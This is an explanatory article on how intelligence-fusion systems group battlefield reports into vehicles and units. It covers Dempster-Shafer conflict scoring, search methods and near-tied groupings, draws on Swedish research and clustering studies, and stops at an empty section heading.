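# When several groupings of intelligence reports fit almost equally well: what an automated system should tell a commander

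## What it means to group intelligence reports, and where the choice arises

Intelligence fusion combines reports from several sensors and sources into one account of a situation. The reports may come from soldiers with binoculars, drones, radar or intercepted radio traffic. Force aggregation is the part of fusion that groups reports into vehicles, vehicles into platoons, and platoons into larger units, so that a commander sees an enemy company on the map instead of several hundred dots. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary from a US defence research committee, already listed "aggregation" as collecting information into higher-level groups.

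A person or a program must first decide which intelligence reports describe the same thing, for example that five sightings are of one tank and three others are of a second tank. The evidence often supports several groupings almost equally well. A system that displays only one of them makes the choice for the commander, who may not know there was a choice.

### What a report contains

*Conflict-based Force Aggregation*, a 2001 Swedish paper by Cantwell, Schubert and Walter, uses reports from a simulated battle. Each report gives the observer, the time, and the observed vehicle's name, position, type and heading. The name is used only to check the results afterwards, and the grouping program never receives it. A real observer could not supply it, because a soldier who spots a tank cannot know whether a colleague on the next hill reported the same tank four minutes earlier. Even the type is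 often vague. The simulator records "unknown" at long range, "tracked vehicle" closer in, and "tank" only with a good view.

In the simulation, a red company of 17 vehicles drove towards a small town defended by a blue company of 17. This produced 356 reports in 13 minutes, about 27 a minute. Nine of the red vehicles never came into view. The other eight account for 152 reports, an average of 19 each. The reports are anonymous, so the program has to work out which ones belong to the same vehicle.

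Suppose one report describes a tank heading south at 10:00, and another describes a tracked vehicle heading south at 10:02, a kilometre and a half further down the road. These could be the same tank driving at 45 kilometres an hour, or two different vehicles. Neither report settles which, so any answer has to come from the other reports around them.

### From sightings to platoons

The program of Cantwell and colleagues works upwards in levels. On the first level, it compares reports in pairs and checks whether both could describe the same vehicle, given the speed the vehicle would have needed and the types and headings reported. It gives each pair a number from 0 to 1, called the conflict, which measures how strongly the evidence counts against putting the two reports in one group. The program then looks for the grouping with the least conflict overall and treats each group as one vehicle.

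On the second level, the program groups the vehicles by the distances between them and their directions of travel, and matches each group against templates, which are descriptions of known unit types. In the Swedish model, a mechanised platoon has four tracked armoured personnel carriers, a tank platoon has five main battle tanks, and an anti-tank platoon has five missile launchers. Three mechanised platoons, one platoon of another kind and a commander make a company, so the procedure can in principle be repeated at higher levels.

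The JDL model, the field's standard description of fusion, makes the same distinction. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, in their 2004 revision, *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, separate matching observations to entities from matching entities to one another. They point out that a brigade can be treated either as a single object with a position and a track or as a structure with parts. Grouping therefore occurs at every level, and the output of a lower level is input to the higher one.

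Mistakes pass from lower levels to higher ones in the same way. *An information fusion demonstrator for tactical intelligence processing in network-based defense* (Ahlberg, Hörling and colleagues, 2007) describes a later Swedish system that in one case inferred eleven vehicles from sightings of ten. It correctly placed nine of these in three platoons, but joined the other two, one of which came from old observations, into a fourth platoon that was wrong.

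### Why a commander should care

Cantwell and colleagues note that it is useful to know about a single vehicle or a tight cluster of vehicles when aiming a precision weapon, but more useful to know about the organised group when trying to understand what the enemy is doing. An operation seldom depends on any one vehicle, and vehicles acting together can pose a far greater threat than the same vehicles acting separately.

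The grouping determines how many enemy vehicles there appear to be. In the 2001 test, the program estimated ten vehicles on the blue side, although fourteen had been in view, because ten were enough to account for all the reports. It estimated nine on the red side, one more than had been in view.

A system can count every vehicle correctly and still group them into the wrong units. In another case from Ahlberg and colleagues, a company of fifteen vehicles left the road and drove into open terrain, where it slowed down and bunched up. The system found all fifteen vehicles but grouped them into two platoons instead of five, because its limit on the distance between vehicles suited a road march.

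Once a group has a type, the staff can also use what is already known about such units, including their role, speed, firepower and how they usually behave, to infer what they may be trying to do. They can also compare the group with the unit's template to see what is missing. If three carriers match a platoon of four, the staff have reason to suspect a fourth nearby and to send a drone to look. If they group the same three with a carrier from the next field, the platoon appears complete and they no longer have that reason to look.

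### Groupings, scores and rivals

A grouping, or partition, divides all the items into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one group. White's lexicon calls a grouping of detections by object a "global association hypothesis". "Hypothesis" is apt because such a grouping is a complete claim about how many objects there are and which object each detection came from.

A score is the number a system minimises or maximises to rank groupings, and it is not necessarily a probability. Cantwell and colleagues describe their values as degrees of fit, and remark that two competing classifications of the same vehicles can both get 0.75. Those values cannot be probabilities, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives cannot add up to more than 1.

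A grouping is near-equal if its score lies within a small, stated margin of the best score found. The margin has to be stated because someone chooses it. Many near-equal groupings differ in ways that no commander would care about. For example, swapping one sighting between two neighbouring tanks of the same platoon hardly changes the map. A rival grouping is a near-equal grouping that gives a materially different account of the situation.

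The red side of the 2001 test shows how rival groupings can arise. Eight vehicles, the true number in view, could have explained the red reports, but the program rejected that explanation as too close to conflict and settled on nine. One of the nine was a tracked vehicle of unspecified type. The program grouped it with four tanks to make a full tank platoon, next to a full mechanised platoon of four carriers. But it could equally have been a fifth carrier, the first sign of a second mechanised platoon still out of sight. Or there may have been no ninth vehicle, and the reports assigned to it belonged to one of the other eight. A commander would respond differently to each of these possibilities. They are only an illustration, because Cantwell and colleagues do not score them against each other.

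Uncertainty about grouping is easy to confuse with uncertainty about position or type, but it concerns how many objects there are. Military displays have long had ways of handling the other two. They can show a position known to within 200 metres as a circle, and they can label an uncertain type with a broader term, such as "tracked vehicle" instead of "tank". Uncertainty about number can't sensibly be shown as a middle value: if the evidence is split between three vehicles and four, "three and a half" describes neither possibility. This uncertainty can remain even when every report is exact. If two observers each fix a tank's position to the metre, but the sightings are five kilometres and ten minutes apart, they may have seen one tank or two. Vague positions and types add to the uncertainty because they allow more groupings to fit.

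### Where the question came from

Near the end of their paper, Cantwell and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, several roughly equal ways of clustering the objects were "more or less the normal state of affairs", though they gave no figures. They considered it more or less arbitrary to pick one and present it as the truth, or even as the most likely description. They asked how a system should present an uncertain conclusion when the same evidence allows rival ones, said the question was not new, and followed it with an argument based on the user's lack of time.

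The method behind their paper grew out of Sweden's hunt for foreign submarines. In 1980 the Swedish navy spent several weeks hunting what it later judged to be two foreign submarines near the country's largest naval base, and reports of intruders kept arriving for more than a decade. Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson (1997), in *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis*, put the total at over 6,000, with a peak of about 1,000 a year between 1986 and 1988. Roughly four fifths were human observations, most of them by civilians. When several similar submarines were present, no report identified which one it concerned. The researchers treated incompatibility between two reports as evidence that they concerned different submarines. For instance, a single submarine might have needed an impossible speed to cause both reports, or a sensor between the two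 positions might have detected nothing.

The number of submarines was unknown too. *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory for an Evidential Intelligence Analysis*, Schubert's summary of a 1994 doctoral thesis, describes a method that looks for the number of submarines and the assignment of reports to them at the same time. The thesis also dealt with a small version of the later question, in which one report fitted two submarines about equally well. Plain sorting gave the report to the slightly better candidate as if the matter were certain, while Schubert's extension kept the report as possible evidence about both.

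Ground forces came next, with more objects and a much faster stream of reports. In a 1998 study for the Swedish government, the American consultancy SAIC identified fusion as critical because the expected flow of information to command posts looked unmanageable without it. NATO's Data Fusion Demonstrator, which ended the same year, was the best-known attempt to date. Ahlberg and colleagues criticize it for lacking a quantitative theory of uncertainty, so it could not estimate how credible its groupings were.

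The 2001 paper applied the submarine method to vehicles and platoons. Two years later, Schubert's *Evidential Force Aggregation* extended the second step, matching finished groups to known units, to handle reports with several vague and uncertain alternatives. *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering* returned to the first step, forming the groups. Its method separates the firm core of each group from the doubtful reports, then uses templates to sort the doubtful ones again.

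Also in 2003, the Swedish Defence Research Agency showed an invited audience the demonstrator that Ahlberg and colleagues describe. In the simulated scenario, an enemy battalion landed north-east of Stockholm. For each group of vehicles, the demonstrator computed a weight for every type of platoon the group might be, but the screen showed only the most likely type.

### Systems in use now

Armed forces now run fusion software on a scale far beyond the Swedish demonstrations. The best-known system is Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the Pentagon, which fuses data streams and intelligence for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports over 100,000 users in September, twice the number in January, and Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reports a Polish contract at the end of November.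 The US Army's TITAN ground station, which fuses geospatial and signals intelligence and nominates targets for analysts to approve or reject, moved into production in September, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, add Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. They count correlating incoming information among the defining functions of a decision support system, meaning software that informs or advises a human decision-maker. How these systems correlate information is mostly not public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven had 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and covers the map display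 and the workflow, but doesn't explain how the software matches one detection to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that classification limits their analysis of current systems. Anduril, whose Lattice network linked TITAN stations in an August exercise, does publish its data format. Its *Get entity* page lists one field for the correlation or decorrelation of an object with another and a separate one for uncertainty about position, but no rule for deciding a match. Warnings about uncertainty in such systems can also miss the grouping problem. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautioned commanders about "irreducible uncertainty", but its example was the enemy's next action. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these systems find rival groupings and drop them, or never look for them.

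## How a system scores groupings and arrives at one

The companies behind current systems keep their matching rules to themselves, but Cantwell and colleagues published theirs in 2001, down to the parameter values.

### Belief mass and Dempster's rule

The arithmetic comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for handling uncertain evidence that dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Each piece of evidence has one unit of belief mass, which an analyst divides among the possibilities. The analyst can assign some of it to a set, such as "tank or carrier", without deciding how to split it between the two. Mass that supports no particular possibility or set stays uncommitted.

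Schubert (1993), in *On Nonspecific Evidence*, gives an example with two burglaries on Baker Street. One witness says the burglar at number one probably had brown hair, which puts 0.8 on brown and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Another witness, who doesn't say which burglary it was, says the burglar might have had red hair. That puts 0.4 on red and leaves 0.6 uncommitted.

Suppose both witnesses are describing the same burglar. Dempster's rule multiplies each share of one witness's mass by each share of the other's. Brown and red together get 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, but one burglar can't have both. The rule discards this 0.32 and scales up the rest to add to 1 again, leaving brown with 0.48 / 0.68, or about 0.71.

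The discarded 0.32 is the conflict. Schubert's method instead keeps it as evidence that the witnesses were describing different burglaries. The same reasoning applies to two sightings of a vehicle.

### Comparing two reports

The 2001 program calculates separate conflicts for speed, type and direction. As the speed a single vehicle would have needed increases from 0 to 22 metres per second (79 km/h), the speed conflict rises only from 0 to 0.01. It then climbs to 1 at 25 metres per second and stays there. Cantwell and colleagues chose these limits because they did not know the true top speed of each vehicle on each kind of ground. They made the conflict rise slightly even at low speeds because they considered a pairing a little more believable the less speed it required.

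The tank was reported at 10:00 and the tracked vehicle at 10:02, a kilometre and a half down the road. If they were the same vehicle, it would have needed to travel at 12.5 metres per second, which gives a speed conflict of 0.006. A required speed of 23 metres per second would have given a conflict of 0.34.

The program arranges vehicle types in a tree, with "unknown" at the root and specific types at the tips. The type conflict between two reports is 0 if they give the same type or if one type lies below the other in the tree, and 1 otherwise. So "tracked vehicle" is compatible with both "tank" and "carrier", although "tank" and "carrier" conflict with each other. The later system of Ahlberg and colleagues uses belief mass, which allows values between 0 and 1. If one report puts 0.5 on tank and another puts 0.5 on carrier, their type conflict is 0.25.

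A difference in heading counts as a conflict only when it is at least 45 degrees and the reports are at most eight seconds apart, since a vehicle can turn. Within those limits, the conflict is the angle between the headings divided by 180 degrees, multiplied by 10 / (10 + t), where t is the gap in seconds. Opposite headings give a conflict of 0.67 at five seconds and 0.56 at eight. Just after eight seconds the conflict drops to zero, so a tiny difference in timing can remove a sizeable conflict.

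The program combines the three into one number for the pair:

C = 1 − (1 − C_speed)(1 − C_type)(1 − C_direction)

Two sightings of a tank 138 metres and six seconds apart, with headings at right angles, have a speed conflict of 0.34, a type conflict of 0 and a direction conflict of 0.31. These combine to a conflict of 0.55. If any one of the three is 1, the combined conflict is 1 and the reports can't belong to the same vehicle.

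For vehicles, the program uses distance instead of speed. It connects each vehicle's reports into a path, assuming steady movement between them. It then takes the median distance between two vehicles over the time when it can place both. Using the median keeps a few misplaced reports from distorting the result. Conflict is at most 0.01 up to 300 metres, then rises to 1 at 1,000 metres. A difference in heading adds conflict in proportion to the angle.

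### Scoring a whole grouping

A grouping may cover hundreds of reports, and the program needs a single score for the whole grouping. In principle, it can combine all the reports in a group with Dempster's rule and take the resulting conflict. *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence* (Schubert, 1996) gives the calculation. The program forms every possible combination of one claim from each report and keeps the combinations whose claims cannot all be true. It then multiplies the masses within each of these combinations and adds the products to get c_i, the conflict for group i.

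Schubert then treats the conflict in each group as evidence against the whole grouping, because a grouping with a bad group in it is a bad grouping. Combining this evidence by Dempster's rule gives the metaconflict:

Mcf = 1 − (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2) … (1 − c_q)

Here q is the number of groups. The best grouping is the one with the lowest metaconflict.

Nothing in this formula counts in favour of a grouping, so in Schubert's 1993 derivation the belief in any grouping is zero. Groupings differ only in plausibility, the share of mass that does not count against them, which equals 1 − Mcf. A grouping with a metaconflict (Mcf) of 0.25 has a plausibility of 0.75, which is not the same as a 75 percent probability.

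Calculating the exact conflict in a large group takes a lot of computing, so Bengtsson and Schubert's *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory* uses the conflicts between pairs instead. Schubert's *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* gives the resulting score as 1 minus the product of (1 − c_ij) over all pairs of items i and j in the same group, where c_ij is the conflict between i and j.

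This shortcut overstates the conflict slightly. If two reports each put 0.5 on "tank" and a third puts 0.5 on "carrier", the exact conflict among them is 0.375, while the pairwise version gives 0.4375. More seriously, comparing pairs misses problems that appear only in larger sets. No platoon in the Swedish model has five carriers, but reports of five carriers driving close together show almost no conflict in any pair.

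### An example with six vehicles

Suppose a program has found six vehicles, A to F, and has to sort them into two platoons. A and B look like tanks. D, E and F look like carriers. C is an unidentified tracked vehicle driving between the others. The conflicts below are invented for illustration.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
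| C | | | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D | | | | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E | | | | | 0.02 |

A and B clearly belong apart from D, E and F, so only C's placement is in doubt. Grouping I, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, has four pairs with a conflict of 0.02 and two with 0.10, so its score is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90² = 0.253. Grouping II, {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, has the same four pairs at 0.02, plus C's conflicts with D, E and F, so its score is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.250.

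The system picks grouping II by a margin of 0.003. If the conflict between C and F were 0.08 instead of 0.07, grouping II would score 0.258 and the system would pick grouping I. Under the 2001 distance rule, 0.01 more conflict corresponds to about seven more metres between two vehicles already over 300 metres apart.

The two groupings mean different things to a commander. Grouping II shows a complete platoon of four carriers, plus two tanks from another platoon. Grouping I shows three tanks and three carriers, which suggests that a fourth carrier is nearby.

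A third possibility is to leave C in a group by itself. That scores 0.078, far better than either, but it needs three groups instead of two.

### When little counts against an item

C is hard to place partly because nobody knows what it is. A vague description conflicts with very little, so a method that counts only conflict has little basis for excluding the item from any group.

Dezert, Smarandache and Tchamova, in *On the Blackman's Association Problem*, built a counterexample from this weakness. A new observation puts a mass of 0.5 on each of two target types and could belong to either of two existing tracks. The first track has the same masses. The second is vague, with 0.1 on each type and 0.8 uncommitted. The observation has a conflict of 0.5 with the matching track and only 0.1 with the vague one, so minimum metaconflict assigns it to the vague track, an assignment that Dezert and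 colleagues call wrong.

Whether it is wrong depends on what the masses mean. If they describe a feature of the target, such as a mixed radar signature, identical masses are a good reason to match the two. But masses can also describe an observer's doubt, and two observers who both can't tell a tank from a carrier have given no evidence that they saw the same vehicle. A soldier's report is closer to the second case, which makes the counterexample much weaker. The preference for vague partners remains, though, and Schubert himself says that zero conflict is "no indication at all" that two items belong together.

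His remedy was to add evidence of attraction. If intercepts suggest that two vehicles are in radio contact, they probably belong to the same unit. Ahlberg and colleagues built this into their system. The program multiplies a grouping's plausibility by (1 − p) for each pair with attraction p that the grouping splits up. Suppose an intercept links C and D with an attraction of only 0.05. Grouping I separates them, so its score worsens from 0.253 to 0.290. Grouping II stays at 0.250, so the gap between the two becomes more than ten times as wide.

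### Searching for the lowest score

There are usually far too many possible groupings for a program to check them all, so it has to search. It first takes logarithms, so that each pair in a group contributes a weight of −log(1 − c) and the program can add weights instead of multiplying factors. With natural logarithms, a conflict of 0.02 has a weight of 0.02, a conflict of 0.90 has a weight of 2.30, and a conflict of 1 has an infinite weight. This doesn't change the order of the groupings, so the one with the lowest sum also has the lowest metaconflict.

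In the six-vehicle example, grouping I has a total weight of 0.292 and grouping II has 0.288. The four easy pairs contribute the same amount to both. The difference comes from C, whose conflicts with A and B weigh 0.211, while its conflicts with D, E and F weigh 0.207.

Schubert's original search moved one report at a time to another group whenever that lowered the score. Schubert acknowledges in *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that this guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a grouping that no single move improves, though a better one may exist. The search was also slow. Bengtsson and Schubert estimated that it would need 76 days to sort 127 pieces of evidence into seven groups.

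They replaced it with a form of annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. Their version borrows its equations from the physics of magnets and works roughly like this:

1. Fix the number of groups, K. Give every report a degree of membership of 1/K in every group, plus a random amount of up to 0.001. Without the random part all the groups would be identical, and nothing would pull them apart.
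2. For each report and each group, add up the report's weights of conflict with the other reports, counting each one according to its membership in that group. This sum is the penalty.
3. Recalculate each membership as exp(−penalty/T), divided by the total of the same expression over all groups. T is called the temperature. When it is high, the penalties hardly matter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the memberships settle. Then lower T by a tenth and start again. Stop when nearly every membership is close to 0 or 1.

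The full formula also has correction terms, including a small penalty for groups of unequal size. Leaving those aside, suppose the group assignments of the other five vehicles are fixed and only C's is not. At a temperature of 1, C's membership in the group with D, E and F is 50.1 percent. It rises to 59 percent at 0.01 and 98 percent at 0.001, so cooling turns a tiny difference in fit into a firm assignment. The final grouping lists C with D, E and F, just as it would if the alternative had fit very badly.

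The new method sorted the 127 pieces of evidence in under nine seconds on a 150 MHz computer, where an earlier neural network had taken about ten minutes. It was less dependable on large problems. Bengtsson and Schubert ran it ten times at each problem size on artificial data for which a grouping with zero conflict always existed. With up to 255 pieces of evidence, at least half of the runs found a perfect grouping. With 2,047 pieces in eleven groups, one run still found a perfect grouping, but the median metaconflict was 0.998, close to the worst possible value. A few misplaced items can push the metaconflict of a large grouping towards 1, so the results were better than the median suggests. Still, a single run on a large problem may miss the best grouping.

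Bengtsson and Schubert explain why the search is harder when several groupings are equally good. As the temperature falls, one part of the data may settle into one good grouping while another part settles into a different one. The two don't fit together at the border, so the result is worse than either grouping applied to all the data.

### Choosing the number of groups

The search needs the number of groups in advance, and the metaconflict can't supply it. Splitting groups never makes the best achievable score worse. If the program takes one item out of a group and puts it in a new group by itself, the conflict in the old group falls or stays the same, and the new group has no conflict because it has no pairs. Schubert proved this in 1993. The best scores for the six vehicles show the pattern:

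| Number of groups | Lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0 |

Taken literally, the method would report six platoons of one vehicle each. In the submarine work, Schubert prevented this by adding prior knowledge about the number of submarines. This adds a factor, (1 − c_0), to the metaconflict, where c_0 is the belief mass on every number of groups other than the one under test. Schubert wrote in *Simultaneous Dempster-Shafer clustering and gradual determination of number of clusters* (1999) that without such a prior there is "nothing to hold the clustering together".

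The staff's prior, meaning what they believed before they saw any reports, can easily decide the outcome. Suppose they are sure that the six vehicles come from either two or three platoons. The system will choose three groups if they gave three platoons a probability above about 0.45, and two groups if they gave it less.

The 2001 paper uses a threshold instead of the prior. The program sorts the reports into one group, then two, and so on, and chooses the first number of groups at which the remaining conflict falls below the threshold. For the 204 reports about blue vehicles, this happened at ten groups. Cantwell and colleagues say they used "some threshold" but don't explain how they chose its value. For the six vehicles, a threshold of 0.3 would give two groups and a threshold of 0.2 would give three.

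Ahlberg and colleagues later tried to let the data decide. With too few groups the conflict is high, because the program has forced different vehicles together. With too many, only a small amount remains, from measurement errors. Somewhere between the two, the curve of conflict against the number of groups should bend. Their program finds the bend in four steps:

1. Plot the logarithm of the total weight of conflict against the number of groups.
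2. Smooth the curve by drawing its lower envelope, a line that runs along the lowest points.
3. Cut the envelope in two at some number of groups and fit a straight line to each part.
4. Try every possible cut and keep the one where the two lines meet at the sharpest bend.

They report good agreement with the number of vehicles observed in their own scenario but give no error rates. The rule still involves hidden choices, such as the base of the logarithm, which can matter because an angle on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. For the six vehicles, the rule gives two groups with natural logarithms and three with logarithms to base 2, if the case of six groups is left out because zero has no logarithm. A curve with more points and a clearer bend would be less sensitive to these choices.

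Statisticians call this kind of rule the elbow method. Erich Schubert of TU Dortmund (a different Schubert) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) that it "severely lacks theoretic support" and that researchers should reject conclusions drawn from it. He was writing about k-means, a common method that groups points around averages, so his criticism doesn't directly cover the Swedish score. However, Ahlberg and colleagues also justify their rule by experiment rather than theory.

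### Matching vehicles to templates

The 2001 program builds possible platoons one vehicle at a time. It starts with single vehicles, tries adding each of the others, and drops any combination that fits too badly. This took two to ten seconds in test cases with 20 to 100 vehicles.

The program gives each possible unit two conflict values. The first is based on how the unit's size compares with a template. For example, three tanks matched to a unit of four have a conflict of 0.25 because a quarter of the unit is missing. The second is the average conflict between pairs of the unit's vehicles. The program combines these two values in the same way it combines conflicts between reports, then combines the results for all the units in a grouping. It looks for the lowest total among sets of units that include every vehicle exactly once.

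Templates can change the ranking, because C can count as either a tank or a carrier. Grouping I then has three of a platoon's five tanks and three of four carriers, for a total of 0.591. Grouping II has two of five tanks and a full set of carriers, for a total of 0.625. Grouping I now ranks first, although it lost on metaconflict. Leaving C by itself, which had by far the best metaconflict of the three, scores 0.928, because a single vehicle matches a platoon template very poorly.

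Cantwell and colleagues call their measure of the match "simplistic". It doesn't account for how common each type of unit is, or how likely the observers were to miss a vehicle. They considered using probabilities, which can account for both, but saw two problems. The chance of spotting a vehicle changes with the terrain, the weather and the sensor. Also, a hypothesis about vehicles a, b and c rests on different data from one about a, b and d, so the two probabilities are hard to compare. The second problem disappears if each hypothesis covers all the vehicles, because every hypothesis then has to explain the same data.

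Schubert illustrates his later extension for vague reports with one report of two vehicles that are probably tanks and another of one or two vehicles that could be tanks or carriers. He compares them with a platoon of four tanks and a platoon of three carriers. His formulas give the tank platoon a fit of 0.625 and the carrier platoon 0.5. The method in *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering* sorts doubtful reports a second time, which makes computing time grow roughly with the cube of the number of reports instead of the square.

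If two unit types fit a group about equally well, the 2001 program can show the operator both, Cantwell and colleagues write. They describe no such option for two groupings that fit about equally well.

### How the method did in the 2001 test

In the simulated battle, the program counted four vehicles too few on the blue side and one too many on the red side. The speed rule explains the low blue count. The program can count two carriers of the same type, 50 metres apart and facing the same way, as one vehicle unless someone reports both within about two seconds. Reports about the blue side arrived on average only once every four seconds.

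A stricter threshold would have brought the blue count closer to the truth but might have pushed the red count further from it, and a looser one would have had the opposite effect. No single threshold for both sides could have corrected both counts.

The blue error carried over into the platoons. The program reported one mechanised platoon (three carriers and an unspecified tracked vehicle) and one anti-tank platoon (two missile launchers and two unspecified tracked vehicles), with two carriers left over. The blue company had only five launchers, so at least nine of the fourteen vehicles in view must have been carriers. Each mechanised platoon had four carriers, so observers had seen vehicles from all three of the company's mechanised platoons.

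## Why many groupings score almost alike, and what then decides between them

Cantwell and colleagues remarked that near-ties were normal but gave no count, so the remark is testimony from three people about one system. However, their published scoring rules show where near-ties come from, and researchers in other fields have counted ties in very similar problems.

### How many groupings there are

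There are five ways to group three items: all together, all apart, or any one apart from the other two. Six items can be grouped in 203 ways and ten in 115,975. Each company in the 2001 test had 17 vehicles, and 17 items can be grouped in about 83 billion ways. There are more reports than vehicles, so the number of possible groupings is much larger for reports. The number of ways to sort the 152 reports about red vehicles into eight groups has 133 digits.

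Having many candidate groupings is not enough to create ties at the top. The six vehicles A to F in the earlier example can form two groups in 31 ways, but only groupings I and II score well, at 0.253 and 0.250. The other 29 all score above 0.99, because each puts a likely tank in the same group as a likely carrier. Groupings I and II nearly tie only because vehicle C fits two groups about equally well. Each further item like C doubles the number of good groupings, as long as the doubtful items don't affect one another. Five such items give 32 good groupings, and twenty give over a million.

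### Why the evidence separates so few of them

One reason many groupings score almost alike is that reports are vague and infrequent. Under the 2001 rules, a difference in heading stops counting once two reports are more than eight seconds apart, and a vehicle of unknown type conflicts with no other type. Often the only remaining source of conflict is the speed a vehicle would need to get from one reported position to the other, and that conflict is at most 0.01 for speeds up to 22 metres per second. At that speed, a vehicle crosses the simulated battlefield, which is ten kilometres wide, in about seven and a half minutes. Two reports of tanks ten kilometres apart therefore have almost no conflict if they are separated by more than that time, and the whole test lasted only 13 minutes. A report that conflicts with nothing fits every group equally well, so with eight groups, three such reports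 produce 512 groupings with identical scores.

Groupings can also score almost alike because the scores are built from pairs. The 2001 program doesn't use templates while it sorts vehicles into groups, because checking relations among more than two items at that stage would take too much computing. Suppose eight carriers drive in a column, 40 metres apart and all heading the same way. Dividing them into the front four and the back four gives a score of 0.026. The front three and the back five give 0.032, which is hardly any worse, although five carriers match no template. The program would catch that mistake at the next step. Templates would not help much with the 35 ways to divide the column into two groups of four, since each gives two complete platoons. All 35 score 0.052 or less, even the one that assigns alternate vehicles to different platoons.

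The number of groups is also unknown, which adds more candidate groupings. The threshold or prior used to choose that number can leave two possibilities, such as eight vehicles and nine, with almost the same score.

Finally, near-ties in separate areas multiply. The 2001 program splits the vehicles into independent sub-problems where it can and solves them one by one. If there are ten such areas, each with six vehicles like A to F and two good groupings, together they give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, overall pictures, with scores between 0.944 and 0.946. That number can exaggerate the difficulty, because an officer responsible for one area still has only two possibilities to consider.

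### Counts from other fields

Biologists and social scientists often divide networks into groups by maximising a score called modularity:

Q = Σ [e_i / m − (d_i / 2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the network, e_i is the number of links inside group i, and d_i is the number of link ends attached to its members. Q is high when groups have many more internal links than chance would produce.

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, showed that merging two groups often lowers the modularity score, Q, very little. If a network has k equally large and loosely connected groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Connected groups can be combined in at least 2^(k−1) ways, which is 524,288 for 20 groups, or about 52 trillion if the network is densely connected. These totals overstate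 the number of near-ties because many of the combinations score badly. Merging everything, for example, lowers Q to zero.

The count is firmer for a ring network from the same paper, which has 24 clusters of five nodes. Every node is linked to the others in its cluster, and a single link joins each pair of neighbouring clusters. Keeping each cluster as its own group gives a Q of 0.8674, and merging all of them in neighbouring pairs gives the maximum, 0.8712. There are 103,682 ways to merge neighbours in pairs or leave clusters single, and all of them score within that range.

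The differences can be large in real networks too. Good and colleagues sampled 1,199 partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium that causes syphilis. They found a broad plateau of high scores with no clear peak. To see whether the good partitions agreed on the biggest groups, they kept the nine largest groups in each and merged the rest. This would have removed most of the disagreements if they had been about small groups, but the average distance between partitions fell by only 0.05 percent. It fell below half its original value only when they kept no more than the two largest groups.

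Good and colleagues expect other scores to behave similarly, but they tested only modularity. They consider the problem less severe in small networks with a few separate groups and no hierarchy. In a hierarchy, exchanging subgroups between two larger groups can change the score very little. This suggests the problem could be serious for armies, where platoons form companies and companies form battalions. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) notes that an influential 2016 review already treated the problem as intrinsic to community detection.

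Correlation clustering is a closer match to the Swedish method. It uses a network in which a positive link means that two items belong together and a negative link means that they belong apart. A grouping's penalty is the number of negative links inside groups plus the number of positive links between groups. In the Swedish system, conflict corresponds to a negative link, and attraction, which Ahlberg and colleagues added, corresponds to a positive one. Once the program takes logarithms, the Swedish score adds a weight for each conflicting pair that a grouping puts together and each attracted pair that it splits, which makes the method correlation clustering with weighted links. The 2001 version had only the negative links and set the number of groups before each search.

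Arinik, Figueiredo and Labatut (2021), in *Multiplicity and Diversity*, generated 22,200 random networks of 16 to 36 nodes in which every pair had a link. They built two, three or four groups into each network, reversed the signs of some links, and had a solver list every grouping with the lowest possible cost. The best grouping was unique in 45 percent of the networks with two built-in groups, 28 percent of those with three, and 21 percent of those with four. These percentages depend heavily on how many badly scrambled networks the sample contained. For networks with 36 nodes and two built-in groups, the results were:

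| Share of links with the wrong sign | Average number of best groupings | Highest number |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.25 | 11 |
| 50% | 9.82 | 159 |
| 90% | 588.30 | 2,767 |

The number of nodes made little difference. Contradictory evidence mattered much more, and even a seven-node network could have 22 best groupings.

Arinik and colleagues also applied the method to the parties in the Syrian war, using a journalist's chart of who was friendly or hostile to whom in 2015. Six groupings tied for the best score. All six left the Islamic State on its own, but only some placed the Kurds with the Syrian government. In one, the government's opponents were split into two camps, with the United States and Turkey on different sides.

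Neither of these studies used battlefield reports. Arınık and colleagues gave every link the same weight, so scores were whole numbers and exact ties were common. With decimal weights, groupings rarely tie exactly, but their scores can be very close. The study didn't count groupings that were only slightly worse than the best. Counting even the exact ties is slow. Arınık, Figueiredo and Labatut (2023), in *Efficient Enumeration of the Optimal Solutions to the Correlation Clustering problem*, report that their earlier method could handle at most 36 nodes and typically took more than a day.

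### Sets of equally good models

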